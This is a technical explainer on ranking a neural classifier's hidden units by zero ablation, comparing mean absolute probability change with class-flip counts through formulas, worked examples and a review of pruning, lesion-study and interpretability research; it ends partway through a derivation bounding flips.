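# Ranking hidden units by ablation: mean absolute probability change and class-flip counts

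## How are hidden units ranked by ablation?

Ranking hidden units by ablation is a way to find which units in a trained neural network most affect its output. One sets a single hidden unit of a trained classifier to zero, runs a set of examples through the network again, and records the average absolute change in the output probability and the number of examples whose predicted class changes. Doing this for every unit, one at a time, gives a list that can be sorted. No single paper seems to have introduced this pair of scores. People have put the method together from network pruning, lesion studies of the brain and interpretability research, and different groups use different names for its parts.

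### The parts of a classifier

A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers, each of which is a row of numbers. To compute each number, the network multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by weights set in training, adds up the results, usually adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. Two common functions are tanh, which squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A hidden unit, or neuron, is one of the numbers in a layer between the input and the output, and its value on a particular example is its activation.

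The last layer produces logits, the scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it into the probability of the positive class. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so the classifier predicts the positive class when the logit is above 0 and the negative class when it is below. With more classes, each class has its own logit, and the softmax function divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The classifier then predicts the class with the highest probability.

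A unit that feeds the output directly adds its activation times its outgoing weight to the logit, and this product is called its contribution. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.75 and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 1.5. Units in earlier layers affect the logit only through other units, so no single product gives their contribution.

The size of a unit's outgoing weights is not a reliable substitute for measuring its importance by ablation. *Skeletonization*, a late-1980s paper by Mozer and Smolensky on trimming networks, gives several reasons. The effects of large weights can cancel out. The units they feed into may be saturated, so that even a large input changes their output little, or may have small outgoing weights themselves. A unit with large weights may also vary so little that a constant could replace it. In one test, a network had four inputs, the first of which determined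 the answer alone. The third input correlated weakly with the answer and ended up with a connection strength of 0.83, about a quarter of the first input's 3.15. But removing the third input raised the error by only 0.06, while removing the first raised it by 5.36.

### The procedure

Ablation means removal; the word comes from surgery. In zero ablation one replaces a unit's activation with 0 on every example and leaves the rest of the network unchanged (other replacement values are possible, such as the unit's average). The examples come from a validation set, which is data that the developer kept out of training, so the outputs are those the network gives on inputs to which nobody fitted it. The steps are these:

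1. Run the validation set through the intact network. For each example, store the output probabilities and the predicted class.
2. Choose a hidden unit and set its activation to 0 on all examples.
3. Run the validation set again.
4. Compare the new outputs with the stored ones, example by example, and compute the two scores.
5. Restore the unit and move on to the next.
6. After the last unit, sort the units by each score.

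The weights stay fixed throughout, and anything random in the network, such as the dropout sometimes used in training, has to be off because it would add noise to the measured change. Step 5 restores each unit so that every unit is tested by removing it alone from an otherwise complete network. When Mozer and Smolensky trimmed networks, they instead removed the least relevant unit permanently, retrained the network and measured again, so their ranking could change after every removal.

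Zeroing a unit's incoming weights does not always remove the unit. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, and it worked in their small digit-recognition network because they had trained it without biases. In a network with biases, the unit stays fixed at whatever value its bias produces, which need not be 0. Setting the activation itself to 0 or zeroing the outgoing weights avoids this problem.

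With $n$ hidden units, the procedure takes $n + 1$ passes over the validation set, one for the baseline and one for each unit. The digit network of Meyes and colleagues had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and a test set of 10,000 images. Ranking all its units would take 31 passes, or 310,000 runs of a very small network, which would take seconds on a present-day laptop. Mozer and Smolensky saw the number of passes as a drawback, so they replaced the full calculation with an estimate from the derivative of the error, which the training algorithm can compute for all units together. For units that feed the output directly, an exact shortcut is to store every activation during the baseline pass and then subtract the unit's contribution from the stored logit. For a unit in an earlier layer, only the layers after it need to run again.

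Neither score requires labels (the correct answers for the examples), because both compare the network's output after ablation with its output before. A developer who has only unlabeled data, such as a month of inputs to a classifier already in service, can therefore compute both. Most older measures need labels. Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, and Meyes and colleagues tracked accuracy.

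### The two scores

Take a classifier with two classes and a validation set of $N$ examples. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the intact network gives to the positive class on example $i$, and let $q_{u,i}$ be the probability it gives with unit $u$ at zero. The mean absolute probability change of unit $u$ is

$$D(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - q_{u,i}|$$

The mean absolute probability change ranges from 0, when the ablation doesn't change the probability on any example, to 1. The absolute value is taken before averaging, so a rise on one example and a fall on another add up instead of canceling.

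The second score is the number of class flips:

$$F(u) = \text{the number of examples } i \text{ for which the predicted class differs before and after the ablation}$$

Dividing $F(u)$ by $N$ gives the flip rate, which can be compared across validation sets of different sizes. An example counts as a flip whether the old prediction was right, the new one is right, or neither is.

With several classes the flip count stays the same, but the probability change needs a wider definition, because a whole list of probabilities can now move. The usual choice for a single example is half the sum of the absolute changes over all classes:

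$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |p_{i,c} - q_{u,i,c}|$$

This is the total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some classes to others. If three classes go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the absolute changes are 0.2, 0 and 0.2. Half their sum is 0.2, the amount that has moved from the first class to the third. The first class still has the highest probability, so there is no flip. With two classes, one gains exactly what the other loses, so half the sum of the absolute changes is $|p_i - q_{u,i}|$, as in the first formula.

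Both quantities were used in a 2019 dispute over attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word of a text counts in certain language models. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) used total variation distance to measure how much a model's output changed when the researchers shuffled those weights. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) used the same test and formula but reported the median change over 100 shuffles of an example, whereas the ablation score is a mean over examples. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) used the flip count, calling the flips decision flips. The researchers set a model's largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted class changed, then did the same with another weight chosen at random. In the great majority of cases, removing the largest weight did not change the decision, so a flip count can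 be low even for the component one would most expect to matter.

### An example with three units

Suppose three tanh units, A, B and C, feed one sigmoid output with no bias. The logit on each example is then the sum of the three units' contributions, and ablating a unit subtracts its contribution from that sum. The validation set has four examples.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Mean absolute change | Class flips |
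|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of A | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Contribution of B | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | | |
| Contribution of C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | | |
| Logit, intact network | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | | |
| Probability, intact network | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.622 | 0.378 | | |
| Probability without A | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.258 | 0 |
| Probability without B | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.438 | 0.562 | 0.092 | 2 |
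| Probability without C | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.321 | 0.679 | 0.182 | 2 |

On example 3, unit C contributes 1.25 to the intact logit of 0.5, so removing C gives a logit of −0.75. The probability falls from 0.622 to 0.321, a change of 0.302 when computed from the unrounded values. It also crosses 0.5, so the example counts as a flip. On example 4, the probability rises by the same amount and also crosses 0.5. On examples 1 and 2, it moves by 0.063 and stays on the same side of 0.5. The mean absolute change over the four examples is 0.182, and the flip count is 2.

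The units rank A, C, B by mean absolute probability change. B and C tie for first by class flips, and A comes last because removing it changes no predicted class.

Mozer and Smolensky found a similar reversal. They trained a network with two hidden units on a rule with one exception. One unit handled the rule, which covered fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs, and the other handled the exception. When they based relevance on absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17, averaged over 100 training runs. When they used squared error for the same networks, the exception unit scored slightly higher, at 0.033 to 0.029. Squaring greatly shrinks small errors, and the remaining errors on the fifteen rule cases were the smallest because such a network always learns the exception last.

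People who compress language models have begun to measure how far the two scores usually diverge. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how small a model that picks from a closed list of options can get before its decisions change, cites work by Almeida Felicio on 802 compressed copies of 19 language models. The median ratio of flip rate to mean total variation was 1.05, so the two numbers were nearly interchangeable. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports measured ratios between 0.98 and 1.30 across 42 full-precision references. *Sirius-Tiamat*'s own experiments showed looser agreement. Among configurations with at least 0.5 percent flips, 57 to 79 percent had a ratio between 0.5 and 2, depending on the group of test items. Total variation was a useful guide to flips when compression rounded the model's numbers, but a poor one when it deleted parts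 of the model. Zeroing a unit is closer to deletion than to rounding. In the three-unit example, the ratio is 0 for A, 2.7 for C and 5.4 for B, but these figures come from four examples chosen to make the point and don't indicate what a real network would give.

### Where the method comes from

Physiologists were destroying parts of brains to learn what they do long before neural networks existed. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* recounts how Georges Cuvier presented Pierre Flourens's experiments with lesions in the nervous systems of various animals to the French Académie des Sciences in 1822. Verma and Kumar (2022), in *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, report that the animals lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum, and motor function and judgment without the cerebrum. Flourens concluded that mental functions are spread over the whole cerebrum.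 Paul Broca came to nearly the opposite view from a patient who could say only "tan". After the man died, Broca examined his brain and found damage in the left frontal lobe, which he took to be the cause of the lost speech. *History, citoarchitecture and neurophysiology of human and non human primates’ parietal lobe* dates this examination to 1861. According to Verma and Kumar, a lesion can show that an area is necessary for a function, because the function is lost when the area is damaged. They add that a stroke gives the researcher no control over the size or place of the damage, and that any lesion study is a study of a diseased brain. The first limit does not apply to a network, where a researcher can remove exactly one unit and put it back afterwards.

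Engineers had a more practical reason to remove units, since a smaller network takes less computation to run and may generalize better. In 1988 Sietsma and Dow described a method in which the designer inspects a trained network for units to cut, such as those whose output never changes or groups whose outputs rise and fall together. Mozer and Smolensky instead scored every unit, both to understand networks and to trim them. Interpretability researchers later removed units to study the network rather than to shrink it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, zeroed hidden units and inputs in language networks and averaged the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Meyes and colleagues modeled their experiments on brain lesions. Their digit network classified 94.6 percent of test images correctly; removing one first-layer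 unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, also judged neurons by how much performance fell without them. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, a study of simulated robot arms, came closest to the label-free scores when they remarked that one might look for a large change in the output rather than only at performance.

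### What "influence" means

A unit near the top of either list has a large effect on the output, and calling it influential means only that.

The two scores do not show whether a unit helps or harms accuracy, because neither formula contains the true class. Suppose that the intact network in the three-unit example classifies all four examples correctly. Removing B then makes it wrong on examples 3 and 4, and accuracy drops from 100 to 50 percent. If the true classes of those two examples were reversed, removing B would instead raise accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. B's scores are 0.092 and 2 in both cases. The measure that Li and colleagues used can distinguish the two cases because it is negative when the model does better without the erased part. They used negative values to find words that had misled a sentiment classifier, such as "lacks" in a favorable film review. A single unit can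 also help on some examples and harm on others. Removing one unit from the digit network of Meyes and colleagues lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

A high rank alone also doesn't show what a unit represents. Li and colleagues tested GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, 50 in this experiment. They zeroed one position at a time, and position 31 dominated on almost every task, from tagging parts of speech to recognizing names. The tasks were so different that its high scores didn't explain why it mattered. In networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part, position 31 lost much of its influence on most tasks but still stood out in predicting how common a word is. This suggested a link to word frequency. When the researchers compared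 the number in that position with word frequency directly, frequency accounted for about 55 percent of its variation.

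## Why average the absolute change in probability over the whole validation set?

Increases and decreases in probability can cancel if we average the signed changes, $q_{u,i} - p_i$, which would be the simplest summary of a unit's effect. In the three-unit example, this average is zero for every unit. Removing A lowers the probability by about 0.26 on examples 1 and 4 and raises it by the same amount on examples 2 and 3. A ranking by signed average would therefore tie A with a unit that has no connection to the output.

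### When rises and falls cancel

Write $S(u)$ for the signed average. Its size can never exceed the mean absolute probability change $D(u)$, and the two are equal only when all of the unit's changes go in the same direction. The gap between them can be expressed as

$$1 - \frac{|S(u)|}{D(u)}$$

which is 0 when nothing cancels and 1 when everything does. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper on finding the components of a language model that cause a given behavior, call this the cancellation ratio. They compute it from changes in loss, the error that training minimizes, which for a classifier is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. They found that effects often cancel across a set of prompts, and so their scores take the absolute value prompt by prompt. They did not measure how much this improved the rankings.

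Taking absolute values doesn't change the size of the average for one common kind of unit, a ReLU unit that feeds a single sigmoid output directly. A ReLU activation is never negative, and the unit's outgoing weight is the same on every example, so the unit's contribution always has the sign of that weight or is zero. If the weight is negative, for example, removing the unit either raises the probability or leaves it unchanged. $D(u)$ is therefore the absolute value of $S(u)$, and the signed average also shows which class the unit favors.

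Most other units can raise a class's probability on some examples and lower it on others. A tanh unit's activation may be positive on one example and negative on the next. A ReLU unit in an earlier layer acts through later units, whose outgoing weights may have opposite signs. It raises the logit when only a later unit with a positive weight is active, and lowers it when only one with a negative weight is active. With three or more classes, even a ReLU unit in the last hidden layer can affect a class's probability in both directions, because it adds to every class's logit. Suppose its weights to classes X, Y and Z are 2, 1 and 0. Removing it raises the probability of Y where X is the main rival, since X's logit falls twice as much as Y's, and lowers the probability of Y where Z is the main rival.

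Signed changes can also cancel when we track the probability of the correct class. If removing a ReLU unit lowers the probability of the positive class by 0.1 on every example, the probability of the correct class falls by 0.1 on positive examples and rises by 0.1 on negative ones. With equal numbers of each in the validation set, the signed average is zero. The absolute change is 0.1 on every example, and with two classes $D(u)$ is the same whichever class's probability we track.

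### Why the first-order effect averages to zero

When the output measure is the loss, training makes the changes cancel. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) bases a pruning method on this observation. The method removes whole feature maps from image classifiers. A feature map is a group of hidden units that apply the same weights at every position in an image.

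Let $h$ be the unit's activation and $C$ the loss on one example. If the loss were a straight-line function of $h$, setting $h$ to zero would change the loss by $-y$, where

$$y = h\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial h}$$

This is the first-order effect of removing the unit, apart from the sign. The average of $y$ over the training set equals the sum, over the unit's outgoing weights, of each weight times the slope of the average loss with respect to that weight. Training adjusts the weights until those slopes are close to zero, so the average of $y$ is close to zero for important and unimportant units alike. Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 pruning method, treated the first-order term as zero for this reason and used the second derivative of the loss instead.

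But $y$ is close to zero only on average, and on individual examples it can be large in either direction. If it follows a normal distribution centered on zero, with standard deviation $s$, then the average of its absolute value is

$$\mathbb{E}|y| = s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,s$$

So a unit whose effect varies twice as much from example to example scores twice as high. Molchanov and colleagues describe this average as proportional to the variance of $y$, but their formula contains the standard deviation, and doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance. The slip doesn't affect the ranking, because a unit with a larger standard deviation also has a larger variance.

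Assuming a normal distribution can affect the ranking. If $y$ for one unit is 1 or −1, equally often, on one example in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is 0.1 but the average of $|y|$ is 0.01. If $y$ for another unit is always 0.05 or −0.05, equally often, its standard deviation and its average $|y|$ are both 0.05. The rarely used unit ranks higher by standard deviation, but its average $|y|$ is a fifth of the other's.

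The argument also doesn't carry over exactly from loss to probability. A ReLU unit that feeds a sigmoid output directly always pushes the probability in the same direction, but its first-order effect on the loss still averages to about zero. This is because a push toward the positive class reduces the loss on positive examples and increases it on negative ones. The slopes are also close to zero on the training data but may not be on a validation set. For both loss and probability, though, a signed average near zero is not evidence that a unit does little.

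### Signed and absolute rankings compared

Molchanov and colleagues also removed feature maps one at a time, measured the loss directly, and ranked the maps in two ways. Oracle-loss uses the signed change in loss, so the first maps to prune are those whose removal lowers the loss most. Oracle-abs uses the absolute change, so the first maps to prune are those whose removal changes the loss least.

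Oracle-abs takes the absolute value after averaging the change in loss over the dataset, so increases on some examples can cancel decreases on others. If removing a map raises the loss by 0.5 on half of the examples and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, oracle-abs is 0, whereas the average absolute change per example is 0.5. The faster score that Molchanov and colleagues computed from $y$ takes the absolute value for each example before averaging, but it only estimates the effect of ablation, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that such gradient estimates can be far off.

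They compared the rankings on VGG-16, an image network with 4,224 feature maps, which they had retrained to recognize 200 bird species. They pruned maps in the order of each ranking, without retraining the network or updating the ranking along the way. To their surprise, the network kept a higher training accuracy under oracle-abs than under the signed ranking. Their explanation is that the signed ranking picks maps whose removal lowers the loss a good deal, and that the network becomes unstable as these changes accumulate.

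This experiment covered one network on one task. The intact network's training loss was 0.00461, and a loss of the usual kind can't fall below zero, so removing units could improve it by at most that small amount. The signed ranking might do better in a network with more errors to correct. The experiment also didn't test a directly measured average of per-example absolute changes, which is the form $D(u)$ takes.

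Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, come closer to testing that form. They removed attention heads from transformers, the networks behind current language models. Attention heads are parallel parts of a layer that each draw information from different words. Their score for a head is the absolute slope of the loss with respect to a switch that turns the head off, averaged over examples. They describe the absolute value as crucial because large positive and negative effects on different examples would otherwise cancel. When they pruned heads in order of this score, a translation model and a text classifier performed better than when they ordered the heads by the signed change in translation quality or accuracy from removing each one alone.

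However, the two rankings differ in more than the sign. One uses slopes of the loss, while the other removes heads and measures the change in a coarser score for the whole test set. In the translation model's encoder, removing a head changed that score by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of 96 heads, and the score rose for four of those eight. It can hardly rank the other 88 reliably, with or without the sign. Absolute values remain standard in this line of work. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) and *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) both use them and give the same reason as Michel and colleagues.

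### What one loses without the sign

*Entropy Meets Importance* also notes that when removing a head lowers the loss on some examples, the absolute score still counts this as importance, so pruning by this score tends to keep harmful heads. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits (sets of components that together carry out a task), has separate measures for two purposes. Its performance ratio is high when the chosen components help the model do the task, and its model distance is low when they reproduce the full model's behavior, including its mistakes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using the performance ratio to find what makes a model do well, and the model distance to explain everything the model does, including unwanted behavior. $D(u)$ is closer in purpose to the model distance.

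For the model distance, the benchmark builds circuits from the components with the largest absolute scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a component that works strongly against the correct answer also has a large absolute score, so it enters the circuit early, and the small circuit then does worse than the full model. A similar problem can arise when someone keeps only the top ten units by $D(u)$ to use as a smaller classifier.

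Absolute scores don't add up to shares of a prediction. In the three-unit example, A's contribution on example 3 goes against the prediction and is three times the size of the final logit. The imbalance can be greater in large models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured how much each component of a language model adds to or subtracts from the prediction. The opposing contributions came to a median of twenty times the net total in the study's main model, and seven times across eighteen models. A unit may therefore have a high $D(u)$ mainly because it offsets other units.

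Fixing this takes little extra computation, because the same passes over the validation set give both $S(u)$ and $D(u)$. One can rank units by $D(u)$ and print $S(u)$ in the next column.

### Why probability

One could also average the absolute change in another output, such as the logit. Probability is practical because its fixed range prevents any single example from adding more than 1 to the total, and because it is often what a classifier's users see. More importantly, it weights examples differently.

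A small shift in the logit changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times the shift. This factor is 0.25 at the decision boundary, $p = 0.5$, and falls toward zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If the logit drops by 1 from 0, the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.269, a change of 0.231. If it drops by 1 from 4, the probability goes from 0.982 to 0.953, a change of 0.029. The same contribution counts about eight times as much in the first case, so ranking by probability change favors units that contribute on examples near the decision boundary.

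The main alternatives are the logit, the loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two classes, the KL divergence on one example is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after ablation. It equals the rise in loss one would expect if the network's original probabilities were exactly right about how often each class occurs, so it serves as a version of the change in loss that needs no labels.

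These measures can put different units on top. Take a validation set with ten uncertain examples, whose logit is 0, and ten confident ones, whose logit is 4. All the confident examples and half of the uncertain ones belong to the positive class. Three units, J, K and L, have the following effects when removed:

| Unit | Effect of removal | Mean absolute probability change | Mean absolute logit change | Mean KL divergence | Mean change in loss |
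|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | Logit falls from 0 to −1 on the ten uncertain examples | 0.116 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| K | Logit falls from 4 to −4 on one confident example | 0.048 | 0.4 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| L | Logit falls from 4 to 2 on the ten confident examples | 0.051 | 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.054 |

Unit J ranks first by change in probability because it acts on the uncertain examples. L ranks first by change in logit, which ignores how confident the network already was. K ranks first by KL divergence and by change in loss. Both measures can grow without limit as a network becomes confidently wrong, so one badly broken prediction can outweigh ten slightly altered ones. Averaging the absolute changes in loss instead of the signed ones would raise J's score from 0.060 to 0.25 and put it ahead of K, because removing J raises the loss on five examples and lowers it on five others.

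Interpretability researchers mostly advise against using probability as the output measure. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared measures for activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on a different text. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier research had found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that make it worse at this task. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on an altered sentence and restored one head at a time to its activation from the original sentence. One of the two harmful heads didn't stand out when they ranked heads by probability. The altered sentence had already reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so the head could hardly reduce it further. When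 they replaced all the names, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither head stood out by probability, though both still did by the difference between the two names' logits.

Their other main experiment tested how the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and there the choice of measure changed which tokens (words or pieces of words) had the larger effect. They added random noise to the name of a subject, such as a landmark, and then restored parts of the network at different tokens of the name. The effects at the last token added up to 1.74 times those at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

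An ordinary classifier rarely starts from a probability of 0.0005 for the answer of interest, but the same problem occurs when the probability is close to 1. For an example with a logit of 4, removing a unit that contributes 3 lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.731, a change of 0.251. Removing a unit that contributes −3 raises it to 0.999, a change of 0.017. The two units have equal and opposite effects on the logit, but the one that supports the prediction scores about fifteen times as high. On confident examples, a ranking by probability change therefore tends to miss units that lower the predicted probability.

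Units that support the prediction can also score near zero if there are enough of them. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which proposed a way of dividing a network's output among its inputs, gives an example in which two inputs each add 100 to the logit. The sigmoid output is then practically 1 and stays there if either input is removed, so the change in probability is practically zero for both. The paper recommends measuring contributions at the logit instead.

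Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give similar advice in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They suggest computing several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most where the measures disagree. *HydraHead* (2026) similarly ranks the 448 attention heads of a small language model by logit difference, then checks the ranking by switching off the top heads and observing the model's behavior. In a two-class network with a single logit, that logit is the difference between the two classes, so following the advice means also recording the mean absolute logit change.

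The change in logit is better for finding out what a unit computes, at least for units that feed the output directly, because a unit's contribution to the logit doesn't depend on what the other units add. If the question is how much a classifier's outputs would change without the unit, probability is the natural measure. It gives extra weight to uncertain examples, which is correct in this case because their outputs would change most.

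That weight depends on how confident the network is overall. Multiplying all logits by 10 would not change any predicted class but would push nearly every probability close to 0 or 1. In the three-unit example, $D(u)$ would fall from 0.258 to 0.007 for A and rise from 0.092 to 0.459 for B and from 0.182 to 0.496 for C. The ranking would change from A, C, B to C, B, A, and each score would be close to the unit's flip rate. So in a very overconfident network, $D(u)$ adds little to a flip count, and a difference in $D(u)$ between two networks may reflect only a difference in confidence.

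### Why the whole set

The change on one example shows what a unit does at one point. Someone who tested only example 1 of the three-unit example would conclude that B does nothing, although removing it moves the probability by 0.184 on examples 3 and 4. Averaging over the validation set estimates the expected effect,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|p(x) - q_u(x)|$$

for an input $x$ drawn from the same source as the validation examples. The estimate has a sampling error, which shrinks as the set grows.

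The average over the validation set estimates a unit's effect only for data from the same source. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on a second test set for each model, with a different kind of text. The effects of removing a head on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one set tended to have the largest effects on the other. This suggests that the top of a ranking may hold for other data, but with a correlation of this size, the order further down could still change considerably.

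The mix of classes alone can change the ranking. Suppose removing one unit changes the probability by an average of 0.30 for positive examples and 0.02 for negative ones, while removing a second unit changes it by an average of 0.06 for both. If 10 percent of the validation examples are positive, the units score 0.048 and 0.06, so the second ranks higher. If half are positive, they score 0.16 and 0.06, so the first ranks higher. If the validation set has a larger share of positive examples than expected in use, a developer can reweight the class averages to match the expected mix without running the network again.

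### Effects on single classes

With hundreds of classes, an average over the whole set can make a unit look unimportant even when a few classes depend on it heavily. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using AlexNet, an early image network that they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of places. They treated each feature map as a unit. One unit in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

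Each class had 200 validation images, or 1/365 of the total, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. The bed unit was not unusual. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but removing any single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

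Morcos and Barrett found that units which respond mainly to one class matter no more to overall accuracy than other units do. In response, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that result but showed that it doesn't hold for accuracy on single classes, which tended to fall more when the more selective units were removed.

They measured accuracy, which can rise or fall when a unit is removed, and it rose slightly for some classes. In the overall figure, these gains cancel some of the losses in other classes. The absolute value in $D(u)$ prevents this cancellation, but averaging can still dilute a large effect on one class. Suppose removing a unit changes the probabilities by 0.23 on average for one class out of 365 and by 0.001 for all the others. Its $D(u)$ is 0.0016, so it ranks below a unit that changes the probabilities by 0.002 for every class.

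The overall average is most likely to mislead when a network is trained without dropout or batch normalization. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer, the largest loss to any class from removing a single unit there became much smaller, because the network spread the information about each class over many units. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, also reduced these losses.

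The remedy is to compute the average separately for each class:

$$D_c(u) = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in c} |p_i - q_{u,i}|$$

where $N_c$ is the number of validation examples in class $c$. With more than two classes, the total variation distance takes the place of $|p_i - q_{u,i}|$. If there are no labels, one can group the examples by the class that the intact network predicts. Since nobody wants to read 365 numbers for every unit, Zhou and colleagues reduced each unit's list of accuracy losses to its maximum, and one can do the same with $D_c(u)$. The maximum should come with the name of the class and its number of examples, because the largest of many averages is often large partly by chance, especially when the classes are small.

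The class averages still leave out variation within a class, which can be measured with a statistic such as the standard deviation of $|p_i - q_{u,i}|$. A unit that changes every probability by 0.05 and a unit that changes one in ten by 0.5 both have a $D(u)$ of 0.05, but their standard deviations are 0 and 0.15. If the spread is large and no class stands out, the affected examples probably have something in common that the labels don't record, and the quickest way to find it is to look at the twenty or so examples whose probabilities changed most.

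## What do class flips show that the average change does not?

A class flip means that removing a unit changed the classifier's decision on an example. The mean absolute probability change measures only how far the probability moved on average. Whether a change of a given size flips the decision depends on its direction and on how close the example was to the decision boundary.

### When a prediction flips

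Take a unit that feeds a binary output directly. Let $z$ be the logit on one example and $c$ the unit's contribution to it, so that removing the unit leaves a logit of $z - c$. The prediction flips when $z$ and $z - c$ have opposite signs. If $z$ is positive, this requires $c > z$, and if $z$ is negative, it requires $c < z$. In both cases the contribution has the same sign as the logit and is larger in size, which we can write as

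$$\frac{c}{z} > 1$$

An example's margin is the size of its logit, $|z|$, or its distance from the decision boundary. A unit supports the current decision when its contribution has the same sign as the logit, and opposes it otherwise. The flip count is therefore the number of examples on which the unit's support is larger than the margin.

This explains why the two measures rank A and B in opposite orders in the three-unit example. On examples 1 and 2, A's support for the decision is 1.5, which is less than the margin of 2, so removing A doesn't change the decision. On examples 3 and 4, A opposes the decision, and removing it raises the margin from 0.5 to 2. Removing A changes the probability by 0.26 on all four examples but never moves it across 0.5. B contributes nothing on examples 1 and 2, but on examples 3 and 4 its support of 0.75 exceeds the margin of 0.5, so removing it flips the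 decision. Removing B therefore flips half of the decisions, even though it changes the probability less than removing A does on every example.

With two classes, removing a unit cannot flip an example on which the unit lowers the predicted class's probability. Such examples still add to the mean absolute probability change, so two units can have the same average but very different flip counts.

For a unit in an earlier layer the condition is the same, except that $c$ is the whole drop in the logit when the unit is gone, which one has to measure by running the later layers. With several classes, each rival class has its own margin. The prediction changes from class $a$ to class $b$ only if

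$$c_a - c_b > z_a - z_b$$

where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the unit's contributions to the two logits. The new winner need not be the old runner-up. Suppose the logits are 3, 2 and 1.5, and the unit contributes 2, 2 and 0. Removing it leaves 1, 0 and 1.5, and the third class wins.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses the ratio $c/z$ as a score for language models. The margin $z$ is the gap between the logits of the correct answer and one alternative, and $c$ is the drop in that gap. In one experiment, a small model chose between two options in questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons together cut the gap by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. A flip count can't distinguish a 27 percent drop from no drop, because a flip requires the whole gap to close.

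In a second experiment, on three models, Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with their activations from a related question, which reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases. The other four cases all had logit gaps of at least 4.6. Yavuz then tried every subset of the 12 neurons and found that no single neuron was enough in 20 of the 28 cases. In those 20, a flip count taken one neuron at a time would have been zero for all 12, but the ratio would still have shown which neurons came closest to reversing the preference. The ratio becomes unstable when the margin is near zero, so its median over a validation set is safer than its mean.

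### How far the scores can diverge

The mean absolute probability change limits how many confident predictions can flip. If an example's probability lies at least $d$ from 0.5, a flip has to move it by at least $d$. Let $k$ be the number of flips on such examples. Their changes alone add up to at least $kd$, and the changes on all $N$ examples add up to $N \cdot D(u)$, so

$$\frac{k}{N} \le \frac{D(u)}{d}$$

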